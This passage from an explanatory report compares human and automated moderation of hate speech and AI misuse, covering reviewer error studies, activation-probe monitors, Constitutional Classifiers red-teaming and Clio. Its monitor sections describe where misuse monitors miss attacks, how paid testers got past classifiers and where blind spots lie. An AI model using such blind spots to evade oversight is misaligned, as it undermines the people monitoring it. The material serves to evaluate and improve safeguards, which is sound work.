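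tweets settled = *M* × 100 × 8 / 3

One moderator therefore accounts for about 267 tweets a day. The study uses engagement as a proxy for exposure to hate, and measures success by the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that falls on tweets the moderators reach.

To estimate actual staffing, the researchers took Twitter's moderator numbers from 2023 and assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate speech. That workforce would have prevented 24.5% of exposure, averaged over the six languages with published numbers. English, French and German users would have benefited noticeably, and Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users hardly at all. Doing much better takes a lot more people:

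| Goal across eight languages | Readers per tweet | Tweets read per hour | Moderators | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure | 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 1.3% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 100 | 26,654 | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 100 | 8,885 | 5.5% |

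Much of the expense comes from languages in which detection is poor, such as Arabic and Turkish. For English alone, preventing 80% of exposure would cost 1.3% of revenue even with three readers per tweet, while the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of revenue. For German, the cost would be about $21 million, less than half the largest fine under the German law then in force. The study concludes that hate stayed online because of how platforms spent their money, not because of limits in detection technology.

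For English and German the arithmetic supports this, although regulators seldom impose the maximum fine and the estimate covers only moderators' wages. The simulation also makes two favorable assumptions. It assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they read, but reviewers make errors. It also ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented, whereas a real platform would have to wait ten minutes to measure it and could prevent only later engagement.

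A more important gap for the dispute over automation is that the study did not test a language model in the moderators' place. It tested GPT-5.1 on whole samples of tweets, nearly all harmless, but did not have it re-examine the top of the ranked list as Azure's language model re-examines flags. The study therefore provides good evidence for having people decide instead of a single automated stage, but no direct evidence for having them decide instead of two automated stages.

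### Reclaimed slurs as a test of context

Context is especially important when moderating slurs. Members of the targeted community may use a slur to express pride or friendship, while an outsider may use the same word to attack them. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether AI systems can tell these uses apart. Their November 2026 audit used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word for gay men and the b-word for women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

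The audit covered four general language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four systems built for moderation, including OpenAI's Omni-Moderation and Meta's LlamaGuard 3. Perspective API served as the older comparison. Agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions to their prompts. The systems did worst on the n-word, where nearly all of them scored below chance.

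Adding definitions helped four systems and made two others worse. The gains did not always reflect better understanding. ShieldGemma, a Google system, had been flagging too many reclaimed uses. When the researchers told it that such uses were allowed, it also became more lenient toward the derogatory posts.

The community members had to assume that the writer belonged to the group in question, but the basic prompt did not include this information, which put the models at a disadvantage. The longer prompt did include it, so part of the improvement may come from this information rather than from the definitions. The sample is also small, and GPT-4o is an old model by late-2026 standards.

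Chance and Chang suggest sending such cases to people. That would help only if the reviewer knew the community's language or something about the writer. A contractor who sees a single post from a stranger lacks the same information the model lacks, and even members of the community did not always agree.

### Cuts at TikTok and Meta

Platforms have since reduced human review by choice. Tonneau and colleagues cite TikTok, which cut hundreds of jobs in 2024 as it shifted toward AI moderation, and Meta, which said in January 2025 that a change of approach would reduce mistakes and protect speech. They argue that moderation without people both leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate posts. They infer this from the 2022 tweets they studied, and do not report either company's error rates before and after the changes. Measuring the effect would require labelling random samples of posts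 from both periods, including posts that the platform left up.

### From public posts to private conversations

Misuse of AI services is rare, as hate speech is, so the lesson about ranking should carry over. A classifier too unreliable to ban anyone can still put the right accounts near the top of a reviewer's list. Just as moderation software can confuse quoting hateful words with using them, software that monitors a chatbot may mistake a crime novelist's questions about murder for misuse. An AI company that dismisses its reviewers may find, as Facebook did, that its software was relying on their decisions.

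Chatbot providers cannot expect the low cost that the study found for preventing exposure to hateful tweets. That cost was low because a few tweets reach most of the audience. 11% of the hateful tweets drew 80% of the engagement, and two thirds drew none in their first ten minutes. A chatbot conversation has an audience of one, and the danger lies in what that person does next. A provider can rank conversations by how serious they look, but it cannot skip a conversation because few people saw it. Its task is closer to the study's other goal, reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets regardless of engagement, which cost about twice as much.

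Conversations also take longer to read than tweets. A reviewer could plausibly read a hundred tweets an hour, but only 20 flagged conversations if each takes three minutes. Conversations give human reviewers and language models far more context, because earlier messages may reveal who the user is and what they want. Users can lie about themselves in both tweets and conversations, but results from isolated tweets may still understate how well humans or models could do with a whole conversation.

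Outsiders have more trouble noticing errors in the monitoring of AI use than in social media moderation. A YouTube uploader can see that a video has been removed, and Tonneau's team could check Twitter's work because the tweets were public. Outside researchers cannot sample a random day of ChatGPT conversations, so evidence of the same quality would have to come from the companies or from auditors they give access to.

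False alarms also cost more privacy in chats than on Twitter, where anyone could already read the posts.

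## How accurately people review rare and machine-flagged cases

Tonneau and colleagues assumed in their simulation that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read. Many arguments for human review similarly assume that a person who opens a flagged exchange will correct the software's mistakes. Psychologists have tested people on comparable work for two decades, though mostly with X-rays and other pictures. People did not do well in these tests, but some of the results suggest how a provider could help its reviewers decide better.

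### People miss what they rarely see

In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching simulated baggage X-rays missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this increase in misses when targets are rare the *low-prevalence effect*.

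Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary workload of an urban hospital's breast screening service, spreading them over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half of the cases showed cancer, and they missed 12%.

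People may miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the invented AI service described earlier, misuse makes up 0.01% of exchanges.

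Haste is part of the explanation, because people who seldom find anything get used to answering "nothing there" quickly, and some of their misses are slips that they notice a moment too late. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), many of the misses disappeared once searchers could correct their last answer. An undo button would be easy to add to a reviewer's screen. But slowing people down has not solved the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed remedies, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed searchers which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

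None of these experiments used chat logs. Skimming a long conversation for one revealing message is a bit like searching a suitcase for a knife, but judging a two-line prompt may not be.

### What filtering does for reviewers, and what it hides

If the effect carries over to text, people who defend human review have a reason to want better filtering software. Filtering removes harmless exchanges, so a larger share of what reviewers read is real misuse, and they should miss less of it.

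In the invented service, a second automated stage could increase the number of real cases caught. With one classifier, 0.9% of flags are correct, and with two good automated stages 45% are. Suppose that reviewers miss 30% of real cases in the first queue and 7% in the second, as the volunteers did at similar prevalence. With one classifier, the reviewers receive 900 real cases and confirm 630. The second stage discards 90 real cases, so they receive only 810, but they confirm about 753, which is 123 more. If reviewers were equally good with both queues, the second stage would reduce the number caught.

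*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the machine did not flag. Reviewers who receive only flagged exchanges cannot avoid errors of omission, because they never see the exchanges that the classifier missed. They also get a skewed picture of misuse, since they see only the kinds that the classifier already detects.

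Someone therefore has to look at unflagged material, and the question is how to choose it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the method used at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. Each post's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

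The constant gives posts with very low scores some chance of selection. When Pinterest estimates how common violations are, it weights each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, which corrects for the oversampling of risky posts. Compared with sampling by views alone, the method raised the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11 times.

That would help an auditor at the invented service, but not enough. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would contain about 0.1 missed cases, so an elevenfold improvement would yield about one. Pinterest can label samples of up to 100,000 posts a day for a single policy area because a language model does the labeling and people check only a random portion. An audit of the software therefore depends on more software, which has its own base-rate problem. If 0.1% of posts break a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% would roughly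 double Pinterest's estimate of how many do.

### When people check a machine's answer

Automation bias may also lead reviewers to accept wrong flags. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied how well people check an AI's answers. They gave 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure supposedly extracted by an AI. The researchers had written the answers themselves, so they knew which were wrong. The first three answers were all correct for some groups and all wrong for others. The researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

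Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures for the wrong year or type of emission, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by applying the definitions in the instructions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference, and neither did the quality of the first three answers. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this half rejected fewer answers than the other half. People who had expressed more scepticism about AI beforehand were more accurate.

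The experiment cannot show whether automation bias explains the 31%, because every participant saw an AI answer and there is no record of how they would have done without one. One table points to a different explanation. The AI's answer for that table was right, but seeing why took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it. People who defer too much to a machine would have accepted that answer. The participants seem instead to have found the rules hard, and a moderator with a long policy manual could easily have the same trouble.

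The finding about extra work applies more directly to review tools. If a reviewer can confirm a flag with one click but must write a justification to dismiss it, the provider should expect fewer dismissals, even if the flags are no more accurate.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

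The researchers randomly assigned 460 participants to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to receive advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among participants who used the fair AI, but those who used the generic AI discriminated against women, and the warning did not prevent this.

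Yet the participants did not always follow the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine, rather than automation bias. The professionals ignored a lot of useful advice, but their choices still reflected some of the AI's discriminatory bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination, which fits the scholar Ben Green's criticism of laws that rely on such oversight.

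The strength of automation bias depends a good deal on who is reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias gave experts a task from their own work, and among the nine that found it, the evidence was much weaker in those that also did this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public on identifying aircraft, and neither group followed wrong AI advice more than 9% of the time. Trained misuse reviewers may therefore resist a wrong flag better than online workers paid by the task, but none of these studies tested misuse reviewers.

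### How often moderators disagree

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the right answer, which in moderation usually comes from other people. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined five years of moderation logs, with 4.3 million entries, from 24 Reddit communities. Moderators disputed one case in seven. Many of the disputes concerned trolling and other behaviour where the user's intent was hard to read. Defenders of human review expect people to be most useful in these cases.

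Reddit's moderators are volunteers, and employees with a shared rulebook may agree more often, but companies still plan for disagreement among paid staff. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok has two people independently label videos for subjective categories such as sexually suggestive content. If they disagree, a third person decides.

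*Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compares language models with human judges, who were two of the study's authors and the moderation service of the social network Bluesky. Any two of the human judges agreed on whether a post was rude 83% to 92% of the time. The language models agreed with Bluesky's service 84% to 91% of the time, so they differed from it about as often as the human judges differed from one another. On questions like rudeness, a model's disagreement with a reviewer does not prove that the model is wrong.

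### People and models on the same videos

For more clear-cut categories, professional reviewers have beaten language models. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to identify content that some advertisers avoid: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and war; and material for children. The table shows four of the seven results. F1 combines precision and recall into a single score with a maximum of 1. The false positive rates are derived from the paper's precision, recall and video counts.

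| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | about 2% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | about 23% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | about 17% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | about 7% | $419 |

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash caught as much as the professionals did, at about a seventeenth of the cost. Its F1 score was only modestly lower, but it wrongly flagged harmless videos roughly ten times as often. These false alarms lowered the score only a little because more than half of the test videos belonged to one of the categories. On a service where misuse is rare, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags.

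Even at the professionals' 2% error rate, reviewers at the invented service would wrongly confirm and sanction about 2,000 of the 99,990 harmless exchanges that one classifier flags each day. That is more than twice the number of real cases in their queue. After two good stages, the same error rate would produce about 20 wrongful sanctions a day.

Levi and colleagues work for Zefr, an advertising-safety company. They used the professional reviewers' own labels as the correct answers, with a senior colleague checking a sample, so the comparison favours people. The models they tested are also old. Pinterest's test had a fairer standard because policy experts set the correct answers for both the reviewers and the model. Dobi and colleagues report that the language model came within about 3.2% of human reviewers' accuracy and 0.5% of their F1 score, and cut the cost per label by about 95%. Pinterest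 uses these labels only to measure how common violations are, never to act against a post or user.

For simpler categories, TikTok has a model label each video first and accepts the label if the model's confidence is high. Otherwise a person labels the video too, and a second person settles any disagreement. For subjective categories, the model replaces one of the two initial reviewers, so a person still sees every video. Chen and colleagues found that TikTok could keep the same labelling quality with 85% less human labour for misleading promotions and 52% less for clickbait, but only 27% less for sexually suggestive content.

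TikTok does not use a second model to break ties, because a second model usually gives the same answer as the first. This is another example of correlated errors. Human reviewers who make different mistakes are useful here even if they are no more accurate than the model, and they are a better check than a slightly more accurate model that repeats the first one's mistakes.

TikTok's most advanced model also made more mistakes in some language groups than in others. For sexually suggestive content, it wrongly flagged 13.2% of harmless videos in the group where it did worst, compared with 8.6% overall. If reviewers adopt a machine's bias, as the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment did, some of that difference will remain after human review. TikTok uses the model's labels to train other systems and to measure how common each kind of problem video is. It decides what to restrict or remove through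 a separate process with its own reviews and appeals.

### Injury to reviewers

Reviewing flagged material can make people ill. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Doctors diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, according to medical reports filed in a Kenyan court in 2024. A settlement is not a court's finding of fault, and the Kenyan moderators were suing over their treatment, so neither case shows what share of all moderators become ill.

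These moderators worked with pictures and videos as well as text. Someone who reviews chats for fraud probably faces less risk than someone who reviews child abuse material or detailed plans to kill.

Chen and colleagues count reduced exposure among the benefits of automation, but filtering can also concentrate exposure on fewer people. With one classifier, the invented service's 630 reviewers share 900 real cases a day, or between one and two each. With two stages, 12 reviewers share 810, or about 68 each, and spend nearly half the day on real misuse. Filtering should make reviewers more accurate, but it could also make the job much harder to bear when the misuse is violent or sexual.

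### Which remedies work

Defenders of human review reply that these faults come from badly organised review and can be fixed with training, rotation, blind second opinions and planted test cases. The evidence is stronger for some of these measures than for others.

Planting test cases among real ones has the most direct support as a way to help people find rare targets. Becker and colleagues asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the images. Mixing 50 test images, each containing a T, among 250 real ones helped the students find more of the real targets. After each test image, the students learned where the T had been. In a later experiment with two possible targets, test images raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant increase in false alarms. Airports already use a similar method, projecting fictitious weapons into X-ray images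 of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

However, when all the test images contained one target, students got no better at finding the other. Other experiments were also less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. These also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each scan.

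It is unclear whether a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which it did and another in which it did not. The evidence is better for having reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced people's over-reliance on AI. For misuse review, a provider would have to mix unflagged exchanges into the queue as well as hide the classifier's score, because a reviewer who sees only flagged exchanges knows that the classifier flagged each one. Adding unflagged exchanges would reduce some users' privacy and make misuse rarer in the queue, unless the provider used invented harmless conversations and added some invented misuse as well.

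Training probably helps with some errors more than others. The participants in Beck's experiment were worst at applying definitions, which a company can teach. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. But the radiologists who missed 30% of the cancers were already experts. Motivation may matter too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that intrinsic motivation reduced misses, though Beck's bonus had no effect.

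Rotating reviewers between kinds of material, or giving them turns away from the worst of it, is a reasonable way to spread the exposure. None of these experiments tested whether rotation protects reviewers' health or affects their accuracy.

A provider could start planting test cases now without reading more of its users' conversations, but it would need to plant many kinds. If Becker's results hold for text, reviewers who practise only on phishing emails will not get better at noticing someone planning an attack.

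## Automated monitors built to detect misuse of AI models

Since 2024, AI companies and researchers have built several monitors specifically for AI models. Some of them examine the calculations inside the model while it produces a reply, which the company running the model can do for every word with little extra computation. A human reviewer has only the text of the exchange. These monitors are better technical evidence for automation than the social media classifiers were, although their headline scores need careful interpretation.

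### The Iris Cyber Probe

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, for each token and uses them to choose what to write next. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The model already computes them, so a probe adds very little computation. In early tests, Anthropic found that simple probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

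*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate monitor, the Iris Cyber Probe. The company Reflection AI built it for its language model, Beam, and published the results in November 2026. The probe is designed to detect cyber misuse, which is hard to identify because a network's defenders and attackers may ask the model for the same thing.

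At each token, the probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam and condenses them into 64 numbers. It uses these to update a running memory of 128 numbers, which carries information forward from earlier in the conversation. From the memory it computes a harm score:

harm score = σ(*w* · *u* + *b*)

Here *u* is the updated memory, *w* and *b* are weights learned in training, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A score above a set threshold raises an alert. The score can rise when a user asks for something harmful and fall when Beam refuses. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, compared with about 501 billion in Beam.

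The training data came from 52,387 conversations. Slightly more than half were from deployment, and outside vendors supplied about one in seven. The rest were generated by an automated attacker, an AI agent that tried to get other AI agents to do harmful things in real or simulated computer systems. A language model then divided each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. It labelled about 1.04 million chunks as harmful or harmless by working through a fixed set of policy questions.

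The researchers compared the probe with *text monitors*, language models that read the conversation. They set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, then tested the monitors on 6,282 other sessions. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Result at the 5% setting | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 as text monitor |
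|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Sessions containing misuse detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless test sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged in a separate set of real coding work | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The large gap between the probe and Kimi K3 in the first row almost disappears in the second, because a session counts as detected if the monitor flags any part of it, and Kimi K3 usually flagged something. The probe is mainly better at finding where the harm occurs. That matters a lot to a company that wants to interrupt a reply, but much less to one deciding which accounts a person should review.

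The probe was also often early enough to be useful, and no human reviewer could interrupt replies that quickly. Its first alert came before or during the first harmful chunk in about two thirds of the 2,828 sessions with misuse. The alert came later in 795 sessions, and the probe raised none in the other 168.

Running the probe on a fifth graphics chip, separate from the four that ran Beam, reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. This figure leaves out the cost of the fifth chip. When the probe shared a chip with Beam, output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word grew from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Few users would notice the delay in either case.

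### One correct flag in 540

A monitor that catches 93% of misuse may still be unfit to work alone, because most of its flags can be wrong when misuse is rare. If 1 case in 10,000 is misuse, as in the invented service, the base-rate formula gives a monitor with 93.1% recall and a 5% false positive rate a precision of 0.19%, so about 1 flag in 540 would be correct. Those headline rates mix results for chunks with results for whole sessions. The rates measured on whole sessions, 94.1% recall and 5.44% false positives, give about 1 in 580.

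The base rate is hypothetical, and the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on it. If 1 case in 1,000 were misuse, about 1 flag in 55 would be correct.

At 10 million cases a day, the probe would produce about 500,000 flags. Checking them at three minutes each would take about 3,100 reviewers, and three minutes is optimistic for sessions with a median length of 19,000 tokens. A stricter threshold would produce fewer flags but miss more misuse. When Alfano and colleagues set the probe to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, its recall on test sessions fell to 80.2%. At that threshold, about 1 flag in 120 would be correct, and the probe would miss about a fifth of the misuse.

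The probe did better on ordinary coding work, where it flagged only 0.56% of sessions at the 5% setting, presumably because few of them resembled an attack. If it caught the same share of misuse as in the main test, about 1 flag in 60 would be correct, so the service would still need a second stage before it banned anyone.

That stage could be automated. If it worked as well as the second stage in the earlier invented example, it would leave about 5,800 flags a day, which about 37 reviewers could check. Roughly one in seven of those flags would be correct.

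A text monitor is an obvious candidate, since Kimi K3 flagged only one of the 3,217 harmless coding sessions. But it scored each session as a whole, using a separately chosen threshold, so the result doesn't show how much misuse it would catch in that role. Separate scores for two monitors also don't show how often both would make the same mistake.

### What the probe's tests leave out

The language model that labelled the chunks left some unlabelled when its policy questions led to conflicting answers. The researchers excluded these chunks from training and scoring, so the 93.1% covers only chunks the model found clear enough to label. The test provides little evidence about ambiguous cases, where people are supposed to be most useful.

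The AI judge's labels were sometimes wrong. In sessions that also contained misuse, the probe flagged 21% of the chunks the judge had labeled harmless. When the researchers read some of those flagged chunks, many seemed harmful. The probe may therefore be better than its score suggests. But the researchers used the judge's labels both to train the probe and to score it, so if the probe learned to miss the same kinds of misuse as the judge, those misses would not count as errors.

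The test sessions also came from the same sources as the training sessions, and results varied between sources. Among sessions from the automated attacker, the probe caught 97.8% of those with misuse and flagged 2.5% of harmless ones. In deployment data, it caught 92.5% and flagged 6.9%. Testing the probe only on generated sessions would therefore overstate how well it works in real use.

Alfano and colleagues did run some tests on unfamiliar material. They replayed successful attacks on Beam that an outside security company's AI agent had recorded. Before monitoring, 8.27% of all attack attempts succeeded. With the probe, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged. But for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The agent was also attacking a system without the probe, and attackers who knew about the probe might find more ways past it.

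On single requests without a long conversation, the probe was no longer ahead. It caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a related problem at Google, where probes trained on short texts did not work reliably on long ones. A provider therefore can't assume that a good test score will hold when people start using its model differently.

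Outsiders have found it hard to check these monitors. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post about an independent benchmark, concluded that none of the commercially available monitoring systems it covered was reliable. The researchers had no access to the monitors that the leading AI companies use themselves.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic already uses two automated stages to guard against a narrower danger, that its models could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company trained the first version of the classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden. For example, the rules might allow help with chemistry homework but forbid instructions for making a chemical weapon. A language model then generates many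 examples of both allowed and forbidden content, and the classifiers are trained on them.

With this method, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples, and it does not need to collect users' real conversations about weapons. However, the generated examples may not look much like what real attackers write.

The first version reduced the success rate of a set of test attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The latest version has two stages, starting with a probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by paying people to try to break it. They counted an attack as a high-risk success if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

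| | First generation | Version of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk successes found by testers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
| Harmless queries refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |

The savings in computing are easy to explain. In an intermediate version, a lightweight classifier sent only about 10% of traffic to one that used more computing, and replacing the lightweight classifier with a probe reduced computing again. The fall in wrongful refusals is also convincing, because Cunningham and colleagues measured it on real traffic.

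The evidence that detection improved in the last step is weaker. Testers found five high-risk successes in 569,000 attempts against the intermediate version, which had two stages but no probe. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts against the latest version would produce one or two. Testers found one, so the lower count could easily be luck. The attempts also varied in skill and effort. Experts working outside the paid programme found attacks on the intermediate version that worked across all the target questions, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic reports that nobody has yet found such an attack on the latest version.

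At the hypothetical base rate of 1 in 10,000, a false positive rate of 0.05% would mean that only about one in six blocked exchanges was real misuse, even if the classifiers caught every case. How much human checking a flag needs depends on what the company intends to do with it. Anthropic can accept this share of false positives when the consequence is a refused reply, because a chemistry student can rephrase the question, but nobody should accept it for a referral to the police.

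### Clio and the misuse nobody listed

Classifiers check for harms that someone has already described. Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 to find other harms. The system groups conversations by subject so that analysts can see what people use Claude for without reading their chats.

In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a language model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the conversations. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or too few separate accounts. For each remaining group, a model uses sample conversations to write a title and summary, again without private details. Another automated check removes any group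 whose summary still contains them. Finally, Clio arranges the groups into broad subjects and narrower ones.

An analyst sees a map of these groups. One group might be titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO", meaning text written to rank highly in search engines. The analyst can see how large the group is and how often Claude refused, but can't see the conversations.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known subjects. Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a separate check on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final summaries. However, *CLIOPATRA* (2026) later showed that summaries from systems of this type can leak private information. The 94% figure also measures how well Clio sorts chats by subject, not how well it detects misuse, since a group correctly labelled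 as being about murder could contain both a novelist's plot and a real plan to kill someone.

When Anthropic uses Clio for enforcement, it removes the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and it can trace results back to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can see the results and read conversations that the system flags. Anyone who cites Clio's privacy protections to argue for automation should therefore say which version they mean.

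Enforcement with Clio has still relied on people. In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic does not ban anyone solely for appearing in a Clio group, because a group may include innocent users.

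Clio can also help audit safety classifiers, a task that random samples handle badly. The researchers had a language model rate how worrying each conversation was, then looked for groups of conversations where its ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. However, this comparison cannot reveal mistakes that the rating model and the classifiers share.

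Clio groups similar conversations, so it is a poor tool for finding rare but serious cases, such as one person planning an attack. The account summaries that Sumers and colleagues developed partly fill this gap because they can bring a single dangerous user to a reviewer's attention.

### Noticing when a classifier gets worse

A classifier that works well in January may miss more misuse by June, because users change what they ask for and attackers adapt. Engineers call this *drift*. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) presents a method that estimates when a safety classifier is wrong and raises an alarm when its mistakes seem to be increasing.

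One way to adapt a ready-made classifier to a company's own written policy is to train two small probes on the classifier's internal activations. A verdict counts as wrong if it conflicts with the policy. One probe handles exchanges that the classifier called safe, where the only possible mistake is a missed violation. The other handles those it called unsafe, where the only possible mistake is blocking something harmless. Each probe estimates the probability that the verdict is right, and the system reverses the verdict if that probability falls below one half.

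Sandoval and Topcu tested this with three classifiers on two datasets. In all six combinations, the system's verdicts agreed with the policy more often than the classifier's did. In the best case, agreement rose from 78.7% to 92.0%. The system caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the classifier had let through. In three combinations, the share of harmless exchanges blocked also rose, by up to 7 percentage points.

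The drift alarm uses the same estimates and doesn't require anyone to label new exchanges. Software counts how often the probes indicate that the classifier's verdict may be wrong and compares this with the normal rate. It keeps a running total of the excess and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. A single doubtful verdict has little effect on the total, but a sustained increase in them soon adds up.

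For each of ten categories of harmful content, the researchers trained the probes without that category and then added it to the traffic. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, ten per category. This is impressive for unfamiliar harms, but in the median run the added material made up 11.5% of traffic by the time the alarm went off. At the invented service, 11.5% of traffic would be more than a million exchanges a day, while misuse totals 1,000. Such an alarm could reveal a large increase in a new kind of misuse but would probably miss a few hundred people planning violence.

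The method is also meant to estimate how many violations the classifier misses, but this too is difficult when misuse is rare. On the test data, the probes' probability estimates were off by more than 1 percentage point on average. At the invented service, missed violations make up only about 0.001% of unflagged exchanges, so an error of that size would be far larger than the rate the company wanted to measure.

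After an alarm, the company labels a batch of new exchanges and retrains the probes. This restored the earlier standard in 79 of the 100 runs with a limited number of labels, and in 87 with more. The remaining runs required retraining the classifier itself. A language model supplied the labels in the experiment, but Sandoval and Topcu designed the method to work with human labels too. People would then supervise the system by examining selected exchanges when it seems to be failing.

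The alarm depends on the probes becoming less confident. If the classifier and the probes both rate a new kind of misuse as harmless, the count doesn't change and no one is alerted.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

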